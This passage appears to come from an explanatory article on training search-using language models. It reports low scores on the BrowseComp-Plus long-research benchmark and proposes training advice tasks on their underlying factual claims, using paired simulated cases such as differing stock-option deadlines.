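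There is much less evidence on long tasks. Qi and colleagues tried their 7-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions that require many searches. It got 3.5% right, compared with 2.7% for GiGPO. Both scores are so low that they show little about whether good timing on short questions helps with long ones.

Advice is harder to train for because these methods need an answer key, and a question such as whether to exercise stock options has no single right answer. A developer could instead train on the factual claims that the advice depends on. For example, two simulated cases could feature the same employee, with 90 days to buy the shares under one agreement and 30 under the other. A model that gave the same deadline in both cases would lose points, and only reading each agreement would let it get both right reliably.
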